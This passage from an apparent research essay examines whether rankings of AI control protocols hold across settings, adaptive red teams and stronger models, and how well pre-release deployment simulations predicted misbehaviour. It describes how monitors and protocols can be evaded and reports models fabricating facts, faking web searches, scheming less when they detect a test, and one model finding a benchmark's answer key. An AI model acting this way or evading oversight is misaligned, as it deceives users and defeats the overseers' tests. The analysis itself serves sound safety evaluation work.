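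The scores did not carry over from the synthetic documents to the books. In a separate check, a word-counting classifier trained on the synthetic documents scored 0.88 on other synthetic documents and 0.32 on the books, where 1 is perfect. This was partly because the synthetic documents named their subjects too often. Deleting the telltale words lowered the models' average score by 3.4 points on the synthetic documents and 1.2 points on the books, but barely changed the order of the models (the correlation between results with and without those words was 0.99). A flaw like this leaves rankings mostly intact because it makes the test easier for all the models at once.

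Bommarito also decided in advance to claim that rankings carried over only if the correlation reached 0.6, with a margin of error that excluded zero, on at least three of four kinds of task and for both natural collections. All four kinds passed. The test was less demanding than it sounds, because he already knew the result for one of the four and all four reused the same documents. When he dropped three weak models, every correlation still passed, but the lowest was 0.66, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.93.

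### Why some rankings hold and others don't

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how far apart the ranked items were. Suppose that the interaction term in the logarithmic equation varies independently from setting to setting, by about the same amount in each. Then the ordinary correlation between results in two settings, which is usually close to the rank correlation, is

correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of interaction)

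If the standard deviation of quality is three times that of the interaction, the correlation is 0.9. If removing the best and worst items makes the two standard deviations equal, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though the settings are as similar as before.

A high correlation may therefore reflect only an obvious hierarchy. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined methods for predicting which of several ready-made image models will do best on a new dataset, without training them all on it. The usual test measures how well a method's predicted order agrees with the real order of 11 models. Singh and colleagues wrote down one fixed order, based mostly on model size, and used it for every dataset without looking at the data. The fixed order scored 0.91 on average on a version of Kendall's measure that gives extra weight to the top places, while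 the best of the real methods scored 0.57.

The fixed order did well because the 11 models included several sizes of the same two designs, and the larger ones nearly always ranked higher. One large model came first on eight of ten datasets. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions, leaving seven models of different designs, every prediction method fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets. Some of the methods' apparent skill therefore came from telling large models from small ones.

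A group of protocols could easily contain a similar hierarchy. If one protocol has no monitoring, a few have a weak monitor and a few have a strong one, the rank correlation between two settings might well be 0.9 even if the order of those with a strong monitor is random. A developer choosing among those would learn little from the correlation. Evaluators could guard against this by checking how well a fixed, common-sense order matches the results, or by recalculating the correlation without the obviously weak entries, as Bommarito did.

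A fixed order doesn't always work so well. *LOVM* (2023) ranked models that handle both images and text by their ImageNet scores. This gives the same order for every dataset, so it missed changes in the real order from one dataset to another.

A low correlation can also mislead. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compared how two performance measures ranked 16 models that match pictures with captions. The measures put 31 of the 120 pairs of models in opposite orders, for a Kendall correlation of 0.48. But the models differed by more than sampling error on both measures in only two of those pairs. The other 29 could as easily be near-ties as real reversals. Counting only the reversals that exceed sampling error gives a fairer idea of how often a ranking is wrong.

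The similarity of the settings must matter too, but it is hard to judge in advance. Recht and colleagues copied the original test as faithfully as they could, and the order held better there than across the endoscopy datasets, which differ in cameras, patients and labelling habits. Bommarito's results fit that pattern less well. His book passages and catalogue records looked very different, since the word-counting classifier trained on the books scored only 0.21 on the records, its worst result anywhere. Yet the 24 models ranked almost identically on the two collections, with a correlation of 0.96. So a large error in predicting scores from one setting to another is not good evidence that the ranking has changed.

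Rankings can also change within the same dataset if the mix of items changes. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, took 125 models that answer questions about a text and sorted the test questions into ten groups by features such as difficulty. A model's score varied across the difficulty groups with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.2 points across random groups. They also found statistically significant changes in the rankings. The groups were extreme by design, ranging from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so a realistic change of mix would usually have a smaller effect.

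Evaluators have the most direct control over the test procedure. In a control evaluation, this includes the share of runs that the safeguards may flag, what counts as a successful attack, and what happens when a monitor's verdict is unreadable. Suppose a test treats an unreadable verdict as an alarm, but a company's software treats it as a pass. A protocol whose monitor often garbles its output could then rank first in the test and last in the company's software, even though the monitor's judgement is the same in both.

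### Models are not protocols

All of these studies rank models, or agents built around them, rather than protocols. Rankings of models probably hold more often than rankings of protocols would, because models differ largely in general ability. A bigger or newer model tends to be better at most things, which is why one dimension could account for almost all the variation in the cybersecurity scores. Nobody has shown that protocols have anything like general ability, and differences in their strengths lead to interactions, as in the database example.

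The evidence applies most directly to protocols that differ only in the monitoring model. A stronger monitor may well be better across many settings for the same reasons that a stronger image model is. The evidence applies least to comparisons between different kinds of safeguard. The closest parallel to those is the agent architectures that Bandel and colleagues tested, but it is imperfect.

Failures under a good protocol are also much rarer than mistakes on a typical benchmark, which makes small leads harder to confirm. If two protocols fail on 2% and 3% of attempts, separate runs of 1,000 attempts give about 20 and 30 failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. If two models make mistakes on 40% and 60% of questions, the ratio is the same, but 1,000 questions are more than enough to tell which is better. A hostile model might also target a protocol's particular weaknesses,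 which has no equivalent when a model classifies photographs.

A direct test would run more protocols through several settings under one procedure and report which pairs changed order by more than sampling error. The comparison of BashArena and LinuxArena by Olmo and colleagues is a start, but it covers only five monitors, too few for a rank correlation to mean much. If the rankings in the two settings were unrelated, the correlation would still be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

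## What happens to a ranking when the attacker adapts or the models get stronger?

A benchmark score is an average over questions that the testers chose beforehand. The red team in a control evaluation keeps changing its approach in search of whatever works best against a particular protocol, and the protocol's score is its failure rate under the most damaging strategy the team found:

reported failure rate = highest failure rate under any strategy the red team found

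This measure averages over tasks and attempts for each strategy, then takes the highest of those averages, so one new strategy can raise it a lot.

### One missing strategy

Take two protocols, P and Q, and two strategies, x and y.

| | Failure rate under x | Failure rate under y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Q | 2% | 30% | 30% |

A red team that finds only x reports 10% for P and 2% for Q, and so prefers Q. An attacker who knows both strategies will use y, and then P is better. Averaging over the two strategies could hide this, because Q has the lower average as long as fewer than about 31% of attempts use y. The mix of coding and database work in the earlier example depended on the company's workload, but here the attacker chooses the mix and has no reason to use x against Q.

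Q's weakness matters only if the attacker knows about it. Q is the better protocol against a model that would never think of y. Control evaluators assume a well-informed attacker out of caution, but this puts P ahead only once someone on the red team has thought of y.

The x-only test understates the worst case by a factor of 1.2 for P (from 10% to 12%) and 15 for Q (from 2% to 30%). Q's score in that test was a fifth of P's, so Q would have stayed ahead if its factor had been less than five times P's. Its factor is 12.5 times P's, so the ranking reverses. The same rule applies to a change of setting, but there evaluators can measure a protocol's interaction with the second setting by testing in it, whereas they cannot measure the effect of strategies that nobody has thought of.

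Finding y doesn't settle the order for good either, since some third strategy might succeed 40% of the time against P and 5% against Q. A reported failure rate is therefore a lower limit on the true worst case, or equivalently an upper limit on safety. The tests show that P's worst case is at least 12% and Q's is at least 30%, but P's could be 13% or 50%, so the tests don't establish which protocol has the higher worst-case failure rate.

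Because of sampling error, the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. If ten strategies each succeed 10% of the time and the red team tries each one 100 times, the highest measured success rate will typically be about 15%. The red team can remove this bias by estimating the chosen strategy's success rate again from new attempts.

Showing that P is safer than Q requires an upper bound on how often P can fail under any attack strategy. A protocol's design occasionally provides one. For example, if P's software sends a random 95% of tasks to a weaker, trusted model, and the untrusted model cannot influence which tasks are sent, then no strategy can succeed on more than 5% of tasks. This design would give up nearly all of the untrusted model's usefulness, and the bound holds only if the software works as described.

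Cryptographers are familiar with such conditions. The US standards institute NIST's 1999 *Status Report on the First Round* of the contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard discusses a candidate cipher, DFC, that came with a proof of security against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to weakened versions of the cipher. DFC's designers agreed that such proofs don't protect against everything outside their domain, but maintained that the proof still added something.

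### Unequal effort can create a ranking

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two methods of attacking the same language model. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. But the method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each goal and kept the most promising result, while the other had one try. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of working, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The method with the higher rate may still be better, but these figures can't show that.

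The same thing can happen to protocols. Suppose protocol R fails every time on 10% of tasks and never on the rest, while protocol S fails on 5% of attempts whatever the task. With one try per task, S looks twice as safe. With 20 tries per task, the attacker succeeds at least once on 10% of tasks under R and on 64% under S. The definition of the score therefore has to include the number of tries. In real use, a failed try may expose the attacker, so a realistic number of tries depends on how often each protocol catches failed tries, which the safety formula in the first section takes into account.

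Effort can also differ in ways a table of results would not show, such as when a red team has spent months on an old protocol and a week on its replacement. A *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting about computer assurance describes an attempt to measure effort. Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden asked students to break into a computer system and recorded how long it took. The times roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, a team with two hours would break in 39% of the time, and a team with eight hours would break in 86% of the time. If the two teams each attacked one of two identical systems, only the eight-hour team would break in about half the time, and a careless reader would conclude that the other team's system was safer.

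Chouldechova and colleagues add that evaluators often cannot correct such comparisons afterwards unless they logged the results in great detail. They can recalculate both scores for the same number of tries if they have the outcome of every try, but not if they have only the two final percentages.

### Why claims of security are hard to confirm

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed attempts to quantify computer security from 1981 to 2008 and found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid. Adam Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that the hypothesis was too broad. He would also dispute that numbers can correctly represent health, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured. Similarly, an AI control protocol's failure rate under a named attack strategy can probably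 be usefully measured, but its safety against every possible attacker is, like overall health, harder to represent with numbers.

Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that watching a system fail shows it is insecure, but no observation can establish that a system is secure, because one that has never failed may still fail later. They argue that the same is true of claims that a measure improves security. If they are right, making relative claims instead of absolute ones does not avoid the problem.

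One of their examples is the claim that a 128-bit cryptographic key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition and implies nothing about outcomes. The extra length makes no difference to the outcome if both keys are trivial to guess, if both are impossible to guess, or if the attacker steals the key. The claim becomes informative when combined with an assumption about the attack, such as that the attacker has to guess the key and that 128 bits make guessing much harder.

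A ranking of protocols should likewise state which strategies it covers and how many tries the attacker gets. Tests can refute the claim that Q fails less often than P under strategies x and y with 20 tries per task. They cannot refute the claim that Q is safer than P against every attacker, because that would require knowing that the worst strategy against P had been found. Herley and van Oorschot also point out that defensive measures accumulate when nobody can refute the claims behind them. This could easily happen to a blue team, which can measure how much a safeguard reduces usefulness but cannot show that the safeguard won't help against undiscovered strategies. It will therefore struggle to justify removing any safeguard.

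Herley and van Oorschot reject the view, held by some security researchers, that intelligent opponents who change their methods put the field beyond ordinary scientific standards. They note that pathogens evolve too, and biologists still study them. That is a good defence of testing, but it gives no reason to trust any particular score. They also quote a 2010 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which observed that attack methods nobody has seen yet contribute nothing to a metric. Sanders (2014), in *Quantitative Security Metrics*, is more hopeful, arguing that imperfect prediction is clearly better than none if people respect its limits. But in keynote slides, Sanders lists as an open challenge whether relative measures of security hold across a wide variety of situations.

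### How far do equal effort and repeated rounds help?

Researchers have repeatedly found that published defences for AI models lost much of their reported robustness once attackers adapted to them. The natural remedy is to give the red team equal time to attack each protocol and to repeat the red-teaming, so that the team can find strategies it missed in earlier rounds.

Repeated rounds are likely to find a strategy of moderate difficulty, but they can easily miss a harder one. If each round has an independent 20% chance of finding y, the chance of still having missed it is 33% after five rounds, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty. If the chance per round is only 1%, twenty rounds will miss it 82% of the time. Rounds by the same people are also not independent, since a team that didn't think of y in one round may well not think of it in the next. A new team with a different background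 would probably help more than extra hours for the old one.

Spending equal red-teaming effort on each protocol removes the advantage of one that has had less attention, but it does not help when one protocol's weakness is harder to find. If P and Q each get five rounds, and the red team finds x immediately against both, the evaluators will still wrongly prefer Q a third of the time. Equal hours may even favour complicated protocols, because a red team can take longer to understand them.

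Evaluators can reduce this error with little extra work by trying every strategy that works against one protocol on all the others. A red team that discovered y while attacking P might think little of it, because it raises P's failure rate only from 10% to 12%. Running it against Q would reveal Q's 30% failure rate. Reporting the worst failure rate found so far after each round also helps. If P's has been level for six rounds and Q's rose in the last two, Q's lead is less certain than the final scores suggest. A level rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the team may only have run out of ideas.

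Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, recommends repeated rounds of finding evidence against a system's security, then repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw. He argues that these rounds never end and that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of mathematical proof to cover its 8,700 lines of code. Four years after they proved that it kept information confidential, a new attack called Spectre extracted secrets from small differences in how long the processor took to run. The proof had not covered these timing differences, and Böhme concludes that seL4 cannot guarantee confidentiality unless its running time is also independent of the secrets it handles.

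Cryptography offers a harder test of the remedy, because the specialists in its public selection contests examine and attack one another's designs. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) compared three such processes and found that the failure rates known so far were higher than one might expect. It warned that the actual rates could be much higher. The rates also differed among the three processes in an unexpected pattern. So even experts may find it hard to judge in advance how thorough a process will be, and evaluators who spend equal effort on two protocols shouldn't assume they have found an equal share of the weaknesses in each.

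### When the models get stronger

Even if the red team had found every strategy that works with today's models, the ranking could change with more capable ones. Suppose each step up in capability doubles protocol M's failure rate and quadruples protocol N's. N could then have the lower failure rate today and the higher one after a few steps.

| Model | M's failure rate | N's failure rate | Safer protocol |
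|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4% | 1% | N |
| One step stronger | 8% | 4% | N |
| Two steps stronger | 16% | 16% | Equal |
| Three steps stronger | 32% | 64% | M |

On a logarithmic scale both curves are straight lines, and N's is steeper. They cross where N's faster growth has used up its lead:

steps until the curves cross = log (M's rate today / N's rate today) / log (N's growth factor / M's growth factor)

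Here that is log 4 / log 2, or two steps. The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect such differences. M might work mainly by withholding access to sensitive systems, and N by having a weaker model read the stronger one's work. Greater intelligence probably helps a model more in misleading a reader than in using a system it cannot reach. If the developer upgraded the reader at each step, N's curve would be flatter and the curves would cross later or not at all.

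Evaluators can estimate growth factors by running the same protocols on older models, but the estimate is least reliable for the protocol that looks best, because it has the fewest failures. If the pattern held, M would fail 2% of the time and N 0.25% of the time with a model one step weaker than today's. In 1,000 attempts, that is about 20 failures for M and two or three for N. N's count could easily be one or five by chance. If N had ten failures with today's model, its estimated growth factor would then be 10 or 2. A factor of 10 would put the crossing less than one step away, while with a factor of 2 the curves would never cross.

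### Scores near 0% and 100%

Protocols are also hard to tell apart on a single model when they rarely fail. If a red team makes 300 attempts against each of two protocols and none succeeds, the protocols tie. But either could have a true failure rate as high as 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts), and one could be 50 times safer than the other. Failure rates of 99% and 99.9% also look almost the same, although the first protocol stops ten times as many attacks. Tests separate protocols best when failure rates are moderate, but a developer who wants to avoid catastrophe wants a rate near 0%.

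Mistakes in scoring make matters worse. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

reported rate = share of real successes recognised × true rate + share of real failures misjudged × (1 − true rate)

If a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of unsuccessful ones as successes, true failure rates of 0.4% and 0.1% appear as 2.35% and 2.09%. The first rate is four times the second but appears only about an eighth higher. Most of the successes the judge counts are false positives, and evaluators would need roughly ten times as many attempts to detect the difference as they would with an error-free judge. No protocol could appear to fail more than 90% of the time.

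This much error only makes the order harder to detect, as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for both protocols. If the rates differ, the judge's errors can create an order where none exists. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outcomes for each. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses successful attacks on the first system and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so evaluators have to check both kinds of error separately for each protocol.

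### Testing again at each step

Developers can limit these risks by repeating the evaluation with every new model before relying on the old ranking. If the factor by which N's failure rate grows between tests is never more than twice the factor for M, a lead of more than a factor of two will last until the next test. N's fourfold lead is enough today, but one step later it has shrunk to twofold, and the developer should have M ready. Frequent testing is a good way to catch this kind of gradual narrowing, and each test improves the estimate of the growth factors.

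Repeated tests give no warning of a sudden change. If strategy y depended on a skill that today's models lack altogether, Q's failure rate would stay at 2% in test after test, then jump to 30% with the first model that has the skill. A test of that model would catch the change if the company ran it before deploying the model and the red team had thought of y. Testing at smaller steps in capability would reveal the jump sooner but wouldn't make it smaller. Developers also can't always choose the size of the steps, because one round of training may improve a model a great deal.

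Red teams can expose some jumps early by supplying the skill the model lacks. In control evaluations, people already do much of the attacker's planning, so a model that plans poorly but can carry out a plan will reveal weaknesses it would not have found alone. This works only while people plan better than the models do. After that, evaluators would have to rely on the model to search for the most damaging attack on the protocol, and a model that recognises the test might not search very hard.

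## How well have tests before release predicted behaviour in use?

All the comparisons so far have been between tests. To find out whether a test predicts behaviour in real use, someone has to record a forecast before a model's release and then count what the model does afterwards. This is hard for a protocol's failure rate, because deliberate attempts at serious harm are too rare to give a reliable rate and the successful ones may go unnoticed. Ordinary misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that isn't done, happens often enough to count. OpenAI has published forecasts of this ordinary misbehaviour for several of its models, together with the outcomes.

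### How OpenAI made its forecasts

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader, another AI model with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, reads these replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader reads a sample of the new model's real conversations, which gives the rate to compare with the forecast.

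The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the team had not looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the team produced them in hindsight.

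Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses some kind of lie, that kind is left out of both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's count in real use, which may differ from how often the models misbehave.

The simulation was compared with two other methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was a forecast that needs no test and repeats the previous model's rate in each category.

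### Order and size

To predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common, the simulation compares simulated rates for the old and new models. This only requires ranking the two models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, for example, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, although both simulated rates were too low.

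The table shows how well each test predicted the order of two models and the size of the rates. The counts in the first two rows cover three releases and the nine content categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the hard prompts. A change is large if the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Test | Direction right, large changes | Direction right, all changes | Average error in the rate |
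|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from recent conversations | 12 of 13 | 20 of 27 | 1.75 times |
| Selected hard prompts | 7 of 13 | 16 of 27 | – |
| Simulation from old public conversations | – | 63.9% | 2.44 times |

The simulation's 12 correct predictions out of 13 cover only changes that turned out to be large, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. On the other 14 changes, the simulation was right eight times, barely better than chance, and the hard prompts were right nine times. A developer can instead go by the size of the predicted change. According to the rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

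Three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes were in one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unacceptable reply to any of the hard extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change three times in a row while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Similarly, protocols that never fail in a control evaluation tie, so the evaluation can't rank them against each other.

Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might be forecast to occur 15 or 6.7 times. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

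The hard prompts were not meant to estimate how often a model fails in use, and raw scores on them can be more than a thousand times the real rate. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violent content in 16.9% of its replies to the hard prompts for that category, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies. To make a forecast, Williams and colleagues had to work out from three earlier models how scores on the hard prompts related to real rates. Even then, they forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for advice on non-violent crime, and the real rate was 11.4. Control settings that leave out the easy cases have the same problem, and their users have no record of past failure rates to help them correct the scores.

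For GPT-5.4, the simulation's rates were more accurate than the converted hard-prompt scores in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would also be more accurate than the simplest forecast, which repeats the previous model's rates, but the results didn't support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average, and if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. An earlier version of the analysis had looked more promising, though still not statistically significant. A copying error in that version had put one of the old rates at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look less accurate than it was.

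The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This pattern is partly inevitable, because the old rate is bound to be a good forecast where little has changed. But the large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simulation was useful for predicting them.

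### When order is harder to predict than size

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older models, held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the resulting rates were within a factor of three of the real rates. But the simulation's predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a category were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

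These results are compatible because many of the models had similar rates of misbehaviour. Suppose two models misbehave 10 and 12 times per 100,000 replies, and the forecast of the ratio between their rates is typically off by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The forecast for each model could easily be within a factor of three of the truth, yet the forecasts would rank the two models correctly only about 67% of the time. If the second model's rate were 30 instead of 12, the ranking would be correct more than 99% of the time.

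When the gap between two options is large compared with the errors their estimates don't share, it is easier to predict which will do better than how well each will do. But when the gap is small, the reverse can be true. A developer choosing between two refined versions of the same protocol may be able to say that both fail on very roughly 1% of attempts but not which fails less.

The errors also varied by category. In a companion post on the public conversations, OpenAI reports that predictions were worst where people's use of ChatGPT had moved furthest from WildChat, especially for misbehaviour in technical work and multi-step tasks. Control evaluations mostly test work of that kind, so out-of-date tasks probably distort their results more than those of a test of ordinary chat.

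### What the correlation of 0.91 measures

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the simulation's forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although the forecasts were no more accurate than the previous model's rates. The correlation is high mostly because some categories are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts, its most common behaviour, in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies. That was almost 150 times as often as its rarest, mentioning in its reasoning that it was being tested, which occurred in 2.2. With rates that far apart, forecasts wrong by a factor of two would barely change the order of the categories.

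For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Nearly all of the agreement therefore comes from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, which anyone with last year's figures already knows. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in tests of image models, where a fixed order based mostly on size looked like skill.

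Correlating the predicted changes with the actual changes is a more demanding check. On the same published rates, that correlation is about 0.4 across the 20 categories, and about 0.7 without the category the simulation predicted worst. The simulation helps predict what a new model will change, but much less than the 0.91 figure suggests.

### Where the large errors came from

The worst forecast was for what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

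Errors like this could come from the conversations, because people use a new model differently, or from the simulated environment, because its software and tools don't behave like real ones. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. Any remaining gap between simulated and real behaviour then had to come from the environment. The difference between the two simulations showed the effect of using older conversations.

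The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the simulation didn't run on the same software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since corrected this.

A mismatch of this kind has little effect on many behaviours but a large effect on one that depends on a particular tool. In a control evaluation it would act as an interaction, making the estimate less accurate for a protocol that relies on that tool but not for others. Companies could check for such mismatches before relying on a test setting. They can't safely have a model attack their real systems, but they can run an honest model in both the test and real use and compare how often the safeguards raise false alarms. If a monitor flags 1% of innocent work in the test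 and 6% in real use, the test setting doesn't match real use, and the failure rates measured there are suspect too.

Tools are a harder problem in software work, where a single task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues tested a remedy on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another language model simulated the commands' results using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of earlier results. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this material and 49.5% when it had it, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. However, the judge was also GPT-5.4, and a stronger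 model might spot more differences.

Olmo and colleagues got their smaller prediction error from simulated tests that work in a similar way, although the "deployment" they predicted was a test set.

A model's rate of misbehaviour in use can change even when the model doesn't, so a forecast from even a perfect simulation could be right in March and wrong in May. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation. A failure rate in use is therefore an average over some period.

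### When a model recognises the test

Simulation from real conversations is also meant to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure how recognisable their tests were, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test.

| Source of the transcript | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
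|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Simulation from real conversations | 5.1% |
| Real use | 5.4% |

The ordinary tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, but in an actual forecast an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that the style isn't its own.

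A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that thoughts about being tested were more likely to affect the model's decisions in those tests than in the simulation.

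If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer wants a model to scheme in no more than 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, but other evidence suggests that being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. The rate in use would then be 25%, above the developer's limit even though the model passed the test. Running the same test more times would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

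Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish claims by how well they hold up. If a model does something in a test, it can do it, whether or not it knew it was being tested. An upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs also holds if the test makes the behaviour more likely than real use does. Claims that a rate stays below some threshold are most at risk, especially for behaviour that a model has reason to hide.

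The order of two models survives if awareness affects both of them equally. Take an extreme case, in which a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test:

rate in the test = share of test tasks it doesn't recognise × rate when it believes the situation is real

Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and model B in 2%. If each recognises 99% of the test tasks as tests and behaves well on those, they will misbehave on 0.1% and 0.02% of the tasks. Both rates are a hundred times too low, but B still correctly ranks as safer, by a factor of five. If B recognises only 90% of the tasks, its measured rate rises to 0.2%, twice A's, and A wrongly ranks as safer.

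Small differences in test awareness matter most when awareness is high. A model that recognises 99% of tests appears half as dangerous as an equally dangerous model that recognises 98%. Choosing the model that looks safest may therefore select for the ability to recognise tests rather than for safety.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models from seven families and found that their ability to detect tests varied with family, size and type of training. It also found that benchmarks for evaluation awareness measure things that are only partly related, so one awareness score per model would not be enough to correct a ranking.

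OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of this difficulty. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less informative. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness in Astra's system card as a limit on what its alignment results show.

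OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation of Astra. Futurum Group's analyst report *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is better evidence of improvement than a test Astra could easily recognise. But the published detection rates for simulated chat come from GPT-5.2, and a model as good at spotting tests as Astra might notice signs that GPT-5.2 missed.

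Developers can't count on models' awareness of being tested going away by itself. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, describes a short training run that began with examples from which the researchers had removed every mention of being tested. The model's awareness still rose during training. The speaker expects the same at any company that trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

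*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including making tests resemble real use, keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, and suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. Suppression is complicated because awareness can push behaviour in either direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning as it responded to risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its limits. Removing the first kind of thought would make the model look safer, but removing the second would have the opposite effect.

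Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's score for ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while answering difficult research questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. A usefulness score based on such questions would overstate how much work the model gets done for a real employer.

The attacking model in a control evaluation has no reason to fake good behaviour, but a capable model used as a reviewer might recognise the test and check more carefully than it would in real use. This would improve the results of a protocol that relies on the reviewer, but not those of one that relies on restricting access, so the test could rank the two protocols in the wrong order.

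### Tests have to be safe

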